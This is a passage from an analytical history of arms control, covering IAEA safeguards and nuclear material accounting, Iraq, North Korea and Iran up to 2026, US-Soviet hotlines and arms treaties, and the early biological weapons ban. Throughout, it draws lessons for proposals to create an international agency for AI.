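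The treaty is openly unequal, yet nearly every country in the world has joined. Most didn't much want a bomb as long as their neighbours didn't have one. For them the situation was close to a stag hunt, and inspections gave each some confidence that the others were keeping their promise. The five recognised nuclear powers have done less well on disarmament. The United States and Russia have far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, mostly because of agreements between them, but none of the five has given up its arsenal.

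The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. It was founded in 1957 and grew out of an American offer to share nuclear technology, which it still promotes. The five nuclear powers admit its inspectors only to sites they choose. The agency cannot punish states, but if its 35-country board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the board can report that state to the Security Council, where the permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

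### How inspectors keep count

A state begins by declaring its nuclear sites and material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, lists 22 declared facilities there, including enrichment plants, research reactors and a waste store. A state must also supply the design of each facility so that inspectors know where material could enter or leave. The original rule let states wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, but the current one requires the design as soon as the government decides to build the facility.

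The operator then keeps a running balance for each part of the plant, much as a bank does for cash:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Inspectors check a state's declared amounts of nuclear material by weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. The declared and measured amounts rarely match exactly, because some material sticks to pipes and every instrument has an error. Inspectors have to judge whether a discrepancy is too large to be innocent.

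Between inspections, cameras record the routes someone could use to move nuclear material, and seals on containers show whether anyone has opened them. If a seal is intact, inspectors don't need to measure everything inside again. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the agency loses it, inspectors may have to measure the whole inventory again, and they may never recover some of the history.

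The agency aims to detect the loss of one "significant quantity" of material early enough for other states to react. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the official definition as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This amount allows for losses in manufacturing, so it is larger than the amount in a finished bomb, such as the about 6 kg of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

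For uranium, the figure includes only uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for a typical weapon. Uranium with a share of 20% or more counts as highly enriched.

The IAEA sets its time limits for detection on the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built and tested every other part of the bomb, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. Detection should therefore take no longer than the state would need to turn the stolen material into bomb components.

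| Material | Significant quantity | Time within which the IAEA aims to detect a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Accounting works well for items that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods, but much less well for material that plants handle in bulk. Suppose a large reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so a thief could take enough for several bombs and the annual balance might still look normal. Plants of this size therefore need more frequent balances, more cameras and inspectors on site nearly all the time.

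### What Iraq hid

All of these methods check whether a state's declaration is correct, but Iraq showed that they could miss what the declaration left out. Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, both in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at places the IAEA didn't know about. The inspectors had no routine right to look there.

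The programme came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. That June a team chased a convoy of lorries out of a military site and photographed the enrichment equipment on board while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq had been using a method from the American wartime bomb project that the United States had since dropped as inefficient, so few people were looking for it. The inspectors also learned that after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had planned to take uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make one bomb before anyone could react.

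The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and nuclear research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit other locations, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces with cloth and test the dust, because enrichment leaves tiny particles that are very hard to clean up.

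The protocol is voluntary, and its coverage is good but incomplete. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both the basic safeguards agreement and the protocol at the end of 2024, and 47 had only the basic agreement. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. For almost all of the rest, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. This reporting is more candid than the assurances about Iraq before 1991, and it shows how much work it takes to establish that a state has no undeclared material.

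### How many states stopped

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. In late 2026 there are nine: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Roughly 30 states have considered or tried building nuclear weapons, and most gave up before they had one.

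The gap between the 25 nuclear-armed states Kennedy warned of and today's nine is a poor measure of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's success. Kennedy was describing what could happen, to build support for a ban on nuclear tests. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so their conduct shouldn't count for or against it. The states that gave up weapons or serious weapons programmes offer better evidence, because the pressures on them are fairly well known.

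| State | What it gave up | Most likely main reasons | The treaty's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Weapons research, in the 1960s | Cost, opposition at home, hope of American protection | Signed in 1968, when the programme was already fading |
| South Korea | A secret programme, in the 1970s | American threats to the alliance | Ratified in 1975 under the same pressure |
| Taiwan | Secret work, in the 1970s and again in the 1980s | American pressure both times | Had ratified in 1970 and continued anyway |
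| South Africa | Six finished bombs, around 1990 | The end of the Cold War and of apartheid | Joined in 1991, after which inspectors checked the dismantling |
| Ukraine | Soviet weapons left on its territory, by 1996 | Money, security assurances, lack of full control over the weapons | Joined in 1994 as part of the deal |
| Libya | A secret enrichment programme, in 2003 | Sanctions, an intercepted shipment, perhaps fear of invasion | A member since 1975 that had been cheating |

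A state with a strong reason to want a bomb usually stopped because a protector threatened to leave, an enemy disappeared, or the burden became too great. The treaty was not the main reason in any of these cases. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argues similarly that West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions after the United States threatened to withdraw its protection.

A list of abandoned programmes leaves out states that never started one. The treaty is most likely to matter for those states, but its effect on them is also the hardest to see. States that don't want weapons are more likely to join, so a simple comparison of members with non-members would overstate the treaty's effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 statistical study, and still found that members were less likely to pursue weapons. The correction depends on how well their model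 predicts which states would have joined anyway. Their result is evidence against the claim that the treaty has no effect, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

The treaty also made outside pressure easier to apply. When Washington pressed South Korea, it could ask for a specific commitment that dozens of other countries had already made. Inspectors can supply evidence that justifies sanctions, and suppliers can refuse to sell a reactor to a country that won't admit inspectors. Alliances and threats probably explain most of the restraint in the difficult cases, while the treaty probably explains a good part of it everywhere else.

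Some states that gave up nuclear weapons or programmes were later attacked, which may make it harder to persuade others to show restraint. Rebels backed by NATO aircraft overthrew Libya's leader eight years after he gave up his nuclear programme. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, but invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

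### North Korea's exit

The IAEA found signs of undeclared plutonium separation in North Korea soon after inspections began. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The inspectors asked to see two waste sites that might show how much it had made. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

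Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have put their supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads.

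The accounting had therefore worked 13 years before the first test, but other states lacked a response that North Korea feared more than it wanted the bomb. A war would have put Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery, in immediate danger, and China was unwilling to let its neighbour collapse. The freeze held back plutonium production for eight years, a substantial benefit, but the exit clause let North Korea build up expertise as a member and then leave.

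### Iran in late 2026

Iran is still a member of the treaty, but inspectors can see almost nothing there. Iran agreed in 2015 to limit uranium enrichment to 3.67% and accept extra inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018. Iran later began enriching far beyond the limit, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

Inspectors continued to visit the declared plants regularly, and their accounting was precise. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, this stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that, by the same yardstick, the stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.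 Iran says its programme is peaceful, but no other state without nuclear weapons has enriched uranium to this level.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over suspected undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The inspectors left for their own safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law. Iran and the IAEA agreed on a new arrangement for inspections in Cairo that September, but Iran cancelled it in November. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026.

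In June 2026 the only site in Iran that inspectors could visit was the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The IAEA did not know exactly where one of the declared enrichment plants was. Satellite pictures had shown vehicles near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but such pictures can't show how much is still inside. In its November report, the IAEA again could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material, and it suggested a gradual return of inspectors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The goal for fresh highly enriched uranium is to detect a loss within a month, but by early December nobody had checked the stockpile for almost 18 months.

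Each side blames the other. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board's meeting on 19 November and said there was no technical obstacle to a visit. Iran's ambassador replied that they were blaming the victim of the attacks, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Ten days later, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026), Iran's nuclear chief said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes. Iran reasonably fears that a precise inventory could help someone choose targets. That fear explains its refusal to open the bombed sites better than its refusal to open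 others. The June report counted ten facilities that were closed to inspectors even though the 2025 strikes had not hit them.

Enforcement has been slow. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, says the board held off reporting Iran to the Security Council at successive meetings from June 2025 to June 2026 to give Iran time to cooperate. The board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that new sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

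The 2015 agreement included a partial solution to that problem. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no member could use its veto to stop them from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025. Russia and China reject the result, and the sanctions have not brought the inspectors back. In November 2026 members of Iran's parliament were debating whether to leave the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

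The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, which may have delayed a weapon, but it also ended the best source of information about the uranium. There is a precedent for this danger in Iraq, whose secret enrichment effort grew much larger after Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981. Any attempt to control AI through the threat of sabotage, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, faces the same trade-off.

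### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". An international authority would inspect AI systems above some level of capability or compute, require audits and restrict how developers use them. They suggested tracking compute and energy use, and thought companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of the requirements. A month later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only the member states could create one.

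The comparison relies on unusual properties of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium in a bomb. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without it, and all of it comes from uranium or thorium. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* shows that UN experts had identified these properties as the basis for control by the end of 1946. A chapter of the Acheson-Lilienthal report is titled "The Problem Has Definable Boundaries". The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip, the physical bottleneck that export controls already use. Several draft treaties would therefore have inspectors count chips.

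The quantity of fissile material is also a lasting measure of danger. Eight kilograms of plutonium was about enough for one bomb in 1970 and still is. But the same amount of compute can train more capable models over time, because training keeps getting more efficient. An agency that wanted to continue controlling a particular dangerous ability would have to keep lowering its compute threshold, and would end up inspecting more and more ordinary computing.

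Enrichment levels help inspectors tell peaceful nuclear work from military work. Power reactors don't need uranium enriched to 60%, so a country that produces it needs to explain why. AI models have no comparable measure that separates peaceful uses from harmful ones.

A kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place, and this is the property that AI inspections would find hardest to replace. If someone takes the plutonium, the inventory shows a loss, at least where measurements are good enough. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so an inventory would show no loss. A thief also needs time to turn plutonium into a weapon, which makes a one-month detection goal useful, but stolen weights can run as soon as the thief has suitable computers. An agency built like the IAEA would therefore be much better at watching for the training of new models than at containing finished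 ones.

An AI agency would also have to inspect different countries from the IAEA. The IAEA works mainly in states that have promised not to build bombs, and it inspects the five recognised nuclear powers only where they allow it. If the leading AI countries had the same exemption, the agency would miss most of the frontier training in the United States and China. To be useful, it would need those countries to admit foreign inspectors and accept limits while they were still ahead, which the 1946 plan would have required and the NPT did not. The United States and the Soviet Union did eventually let each other's inspectors into their missile bases, but only after a four-decade arms race.

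## Hotlines and arms limits between the United States and the Soviet Union

The United States and the Soviet Union began making agreements about nuclear danger decades before either let in the other's inspectors. The first ones covered communication, accidents and the conduct of warships, not limits on weapons. Each side could benefit from them even if it expected the worst of the other.

### The letter that took eleven hours

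In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to him suggesting a way to end the crisis. According to the State Department's heading on the letter, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), a messenger delivered it to the American embassy in Moscow at 9:43 a.m. Washington time. Embassy staff then had to translate, encode and transmit it. The full text went to the White House at 9:15 p.m., eleven and a half hours later.

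By the next morning Moscow radio was broadcasting a second letter with stiffer terms, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess which one to answer. Khrushchev also used the radio to announce on 28 October that he would remove the missiles. Kennedy replied the same day, explaining in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) that the official text had not yet reached him. Radio was fast but public, so neither leader could use it for a concession he wanted to keep quiet. The most delicate part of the bargain, the removal of American missiles from Turkey, depended on a private meeting between the president's brother and the Soviet ambassador.

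Both governments had proposed better communications earlier in 1962, but as part of draft treaties for general disarmament that were making no progress. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the Soviet proposals could not be separated from the rest of the Soviet programme. That December the United States suggested taking up such measures one at a time. The two sides signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, about eight months after the crisis.

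The hotline carried only text, although films show it as a red telephone. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* gives the route of the main cable, from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a teletype machine at each end. A radio circuit served as backup. Leaders wrote in their own language and the receiving side translated, which avoided the misunderstandings of a live conversation and gave everyone time to think. Each government supplied random key tapes for its messages through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its own codes. Each also had to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The agreement required no inspection because both sides would notice a dead line.

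Washington and Moscow used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the United States told Moscow that the aircraft it was sending towards the scene were going to investigate. Two days later the Soviet premier used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting. In 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the invasion continued. A hotline can correct a mistake about what the other side is doing but can't change its aims. Nobody can show that the hotline prevented a war, though it cost very little. Kennedy called the agreement "a limited but practical step" in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, when the two sides signed it.

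### Accidents, ships and locks

In the Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971, the two governments promised to warn each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war. They also agreed to report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. Each side would give advance notice of missile tests that flew beyond its borders towards the other. If a weapon went astray, its owner would try to make it harmless. The AI incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 is a broadly similar commitment.

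Such a promise is hardest to keep when the accident is embarrassing. In November 1979 a training exercise fed into American warning computers made it look as if a large Soviet attack had begun. Officers found the error within minutes, but the story reached the press, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter five days later to complain of the danger. The Soviet Union did better in October 1986, when an explosion crippled one of its nuclear missile submarines near Bermuda and it told Washington before it told the public. Mikhail Gorbachev was by then in power, and secrecy had done damage after the Chernobyl reactor accident only six months earlier.

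Through the 1960s, American and Soviet warships routinely shadowed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, the two countries agreed that their ships would keep their distance, stop simulating attacks and shining searchlights into each other's bridges, and use a common set of signals. The navies sent complaints through naval attachés instead of the newspapers, and their officers met every year to review them.

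The evidence that incidents fell is good, though not precise. The US navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1985 that they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, and the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones reached the same conclusion in a study that year. The figures came from the navies themselves, and warmer relations in the 1970s probably account for some of the fall. But the Soviet fleet was sailing much more widely by then, which should have produced more encounters, and the improvement outlasted the warm relations. The agreement did less to prevent deliberate acts. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea to push them out of waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

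The United States also shared the idea of permissive action links, devices that stop a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. It began fitting them to its own weapons in the early 1960s. Americans would be safer if Soviet weapons had locks too, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war as easily as an American one. John McNaughton, a Pentagon lawyer, therefore described the concept in a public speech in December 1962. He kept the engineering secret because details could have helped someone defeat the American locks. The Soviet Union developed its own controls, but it is unclear how much they owed to the American example. Sharing gets harder when the concept isn't enough and engineers have to discuss the details. In the 1990s American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on guarding nuclear material, until accusations of Chinese spying ended the exchange.

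### What satellites could count

Limits on weapons required each side to know what the other had, which restricted the limits they could agree on, as an early attempt to ban nuclear tests showed. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and left underground tests legal.

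The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements, signed in Moscow in May 1972. Each country checked the other's compliance through "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites, radars and listening posts that a country operates from outside the other's territory. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide what that equipment was meant to detect. A joint commission met in private to discuss anything that looked suspicious.

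The SALT Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, at 1,054 land-based ones for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, with separate ceilings for submarines. It counted launchers because satellites could photograph missile silos, which are large concrete structures that take many months to build. Satellites couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit them. Both sides put several warheads on each missile, and each more than doubled its strategic warheads between 1970 and 1980, so the launcher limits that satellites had made possible mattered less every year.

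The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was easier to check by satellite. It restricted each side to two sites for defences against long-range missiles, and later to one. If one side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through, so limiting defences removed a reason to expand the arsenals. A nationwide defence would need enormous radars, which take years to build. In 1983 American satellites spotted one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. Moscow insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the Soviet Union agreed to tear the radar down. The United States had detected the violation long before the radar was finished, but getting it remedied took six years and a new leadership in Moscow.

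| Agreement | Main limit | How each side checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT Interim Agreement, 1972 | Number of missile launchers | Satellites and other remote sensors | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences at two sites each, later one | Satellites and other remote sensors | US withdrawal in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | The same, plus inspectors until 2001 | US withdrawal in 2019 |
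| START, 1991 | 6,000 warheads each under the treaty's counting rules | The same, plus inspectors and data exchanges | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | The same, with fewer inspections | Expired in February 2026 |

### Why inspectors came later

By 1972 each superpower had been photographing the other from space for about a decade, so accepting satellite monitoring in a treaty revealed almost nothing new. Inspectors on the ground would have learned much more. Soviet leaders had long treated inspection as a cover for spying, and with some reason, because in the 1950s secrecy hid how few long-range weapons they had. A government that controlled its citizens' contact with foreigners was also reluctant to let American officers tour its factories.

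In the 1980s, the weapons became harder to count from above because both sides had built missiles that could be moved by lorry and small cruise missiles that were easy to hide. Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to cut military spending and was much less attached to secrecy. Once the Soviet Union began accepting intrusive checks, the United States became wary of them too. American negotiators had been asking for inspections anywhere at short notice, but they dropped the demand in 1987, when it became possible that Soviet inspectors would visit American intelligence sites and private weapons factories.

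The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned a class of missile. The ban was easier to verify than a ceiling because a single banned missile anywhere was a violation. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while the other side's inspectors watched. Inspectors first visited the declared bases to check the starting numbers. After that each side could make up to 185 short-notice visits over 13 years, starting at 20 a year and falling to ten. Up to 30 American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, 1,000 km east of Moscow. The factory made a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one, so the inspectors measured what came out and X-rayed some of it. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch outside a plant in Utah.

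The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, applied these methods to long-range weapons. Every six months each side gave the other a list of its missiles, bombers and bases, and it reported changes as they happened. New START simplified the system in 2010. Inspectors checking warheads arrived in the country and then named the missile base they wanted to see. The hosts had to stop moving missiles at the base and tell the inspectors how many warheads each one carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the hosts took off its nose cone. A cover hid the design of the warheads but let the inspectors count them.

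Checking a few missiles at random can reveal large-scale cheating. Suppose a country lists 400 missiles but secretly puts extra warheads on 40 of them. Each inspection of one missile then has a 10% chance of finding a false entry. With ten inspections a year, the most that New START allowed at missile bases, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Over two years it rises to 88%. If the country cheats on only four missiles, the yearly chance is less than 10%, but four missiles would hardly alter the balance between two large arsenals. Inspections on this scale can therefore deter militarily significant cheating even if they miss some violations. The two countries carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

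### How the limits ended

The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, because it wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea. The withdrawal was legal and took effect six months later. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

The INF Treaty broke down over an accusation of cheating. From 2014 the United States said Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied it and accused the United States of building launchers in Europe that could fire banned missiles. Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2001, so neither side could use them to settle the dispute. The American government also pointed out that China, which was not a party to the treaty, had built large numbers of the missiles the treaty barred the United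 States from having. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

New START broke down in stages. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to respect those limits informally for a year after the treaty expired. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Trump at first called this a "good idea" but that Russia had received no formal answer by the day before the treaty expired. On 5 February 2026, the day it ended, Trump called for a new, modernised treaty instead.

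No binding agreement has replaced New START. Russia's foreign minister told parliament that month that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed a six-month understanding, which the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described as a handshake deal to do nothing drastic. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. By October, the Russian newspaper Kommersant was reporting in *Садитесь, тройка!* that the two countries had no formal or tacit limits and were holding no talks on new ones.

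Each side must therefore estimate the other's warheads without on-site inspections, as in 1972. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that if the United States began an expansion, Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster. Both may stay near the old numbers for now, since adding warheads costs money and invites a response. But with only estimates, either could mistake the other's preparations for an actual expansion.

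The less demanding measures have lasted longer. According to Kommersant, the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is still in force. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that the two countries still carry out Cold War measures to reduce nuclear risk. They have an agreement to announce missile launches in advance, and risk reduction centres that pass on these notices around the clock. On 11 September 2001, the American centre assured Moscow that the US military alert was not aimed at Russia. These arrangements cost little and don't require either side to give up a weapon, so leaders have little to gain by cancelling them.

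### Bringing in China

A summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 brought the leaders of the United States, Russia and China together for the first time. Their joint declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. The first repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The second promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A week later his aide Yuri Ushakov said that the three countries had not yet scheduled separate consultations on nuclear risks, though their diplomats could arrange further steps themselves, according to the Russian agency Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026).

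There are good reasons not to expect much. The White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022) contains the same sentence about nuclear war, and Russia endorsed it seven weeks before invading Ukraine. The United States and China held arms control talks in November 2023, but China later refused to continue them because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. China also has less reason than Russia to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States.

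Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis, argues that a better offer would not remove China's objection to openness. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its force must be able to survive an attack and retaliate. Publishing the location of a small force would give an attacker a list of targets. This is a serious argument, but the Soviet Union also hid its forces while they were weak and opened them to inspectors once they were large. China may follow the same course and accept inspectors only after a long expansion.

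In the meantime, measures that don't require China to reveal its secrets have a better chance. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement before the summit omitted China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. The omission may mean nothing, but Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism among the three countries. China already has a launch-notice agreement with Russia, and it voluntarily warned the United States before long-range missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations therefore suggests a three-way launch-notice agreement and a Chinese risk reduction centre. A more ambitious suggestion is that all three countries could voluntarily observe New START's limit of 700 deployed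 missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach. The Council warns that such a limit could become unstable without formal verification.

### Does arms control come only when it is least needed?

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control fails because states that might fight each other need it most but can't agree to it, while states that can agree are no longer likely to fight. Much of the record fits his argument. The Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks in 1983, when relations were at their worst, and signed the treaty once they had improved. START was signed in 1991, five months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. That autumn Bush and Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty, which suggests that friendlier relations were responsible for much of the arms reduction.

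Gray's argument fits the light measures and the 1972 agreements much less well. In April 1972 American bombs hit Soviet merchant ships in the Vietnamese port of Haiphong, and in May the United States mined the harbour. Brezhnev still received President Nixon in Moscow two weeks later, and they signed the ABM Treaty and SALT while the United States was fighting in Vietnam and the Soviet Union was supplying the other side. Neither government had to trust the other, because satellites would show most large violations in time to respond.

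Gray's argument is strongest against deep cuts with inspectors, which the two countries agreed to only after relations improved. But such cuts can outlast the good relations that made them possible. When Russia and the United States became enemies again in the 2010s, the missiles that could once reach European capitals within minutes had been gone for more than 20 years, and Russia had to develop and build new ones to recover even part of what it had given up.

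## The bans on biological and chemical weapons, without and with inspectors

Unlike the missiles that the INF Treaty banned, germs and toxic chemicals also have peaceful uses, which makes them harder to police. Laboratories grow anthrax bacteria to make vaccines, and factories use phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, to make plastics. Two treaties ban the weapons but allow the peaceful uses. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects military sites and private factories.

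### A ban with nobody to check it

Members of the biological convention promise never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types or amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also promise not to build weapons to deliver them, and not to help anyone else get any of these. Each member had nine months to destroy whatever it held.

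The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germs according to the purpose they are held for, with no list of forbidden organisms. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. It allows the ban to cover organisms nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972. The drawback is that a tank of anthrax bacteria may be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where a veto can block an investigation.

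The ban on biological weapons came about because Britain proposed in 1969 to deal with them separately from chemical weapons. The Soviet Union objected that this might intensify the chemical arms race. The United States sided with Britain, as the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* explains. Many armies kept chemical weapons to deter others from using them, and would not give them up without reliable assurance that their rivals had done the same. Biological weapons looked easier to ban. President Nixon renounced them unconditionally in November 1969, before any treaty required it, and in March 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a ban on biological weapons alone.

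Asia Times' *Nobody is checking on bioweapons violations* (2021) claims that Britain's first proposal included on-site inspections and that the Soviet Union agreed only after they were removed. This account may put too much of the responsibility on the Soviet Union. The United States also doubted that anyone could verify such a ban, and it had little to lose by signing because it had nuclear weapons and had already given up its biological weapons. France abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the text, partly because it thought the controls were inadequate, and China called the treaty a "sham".

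### Biopreparat and the deaths in Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments appointed to keep the treaty's official documents, violated it from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat and military laboratories turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Estimates put the whole programme's staff in the tens of thousands.

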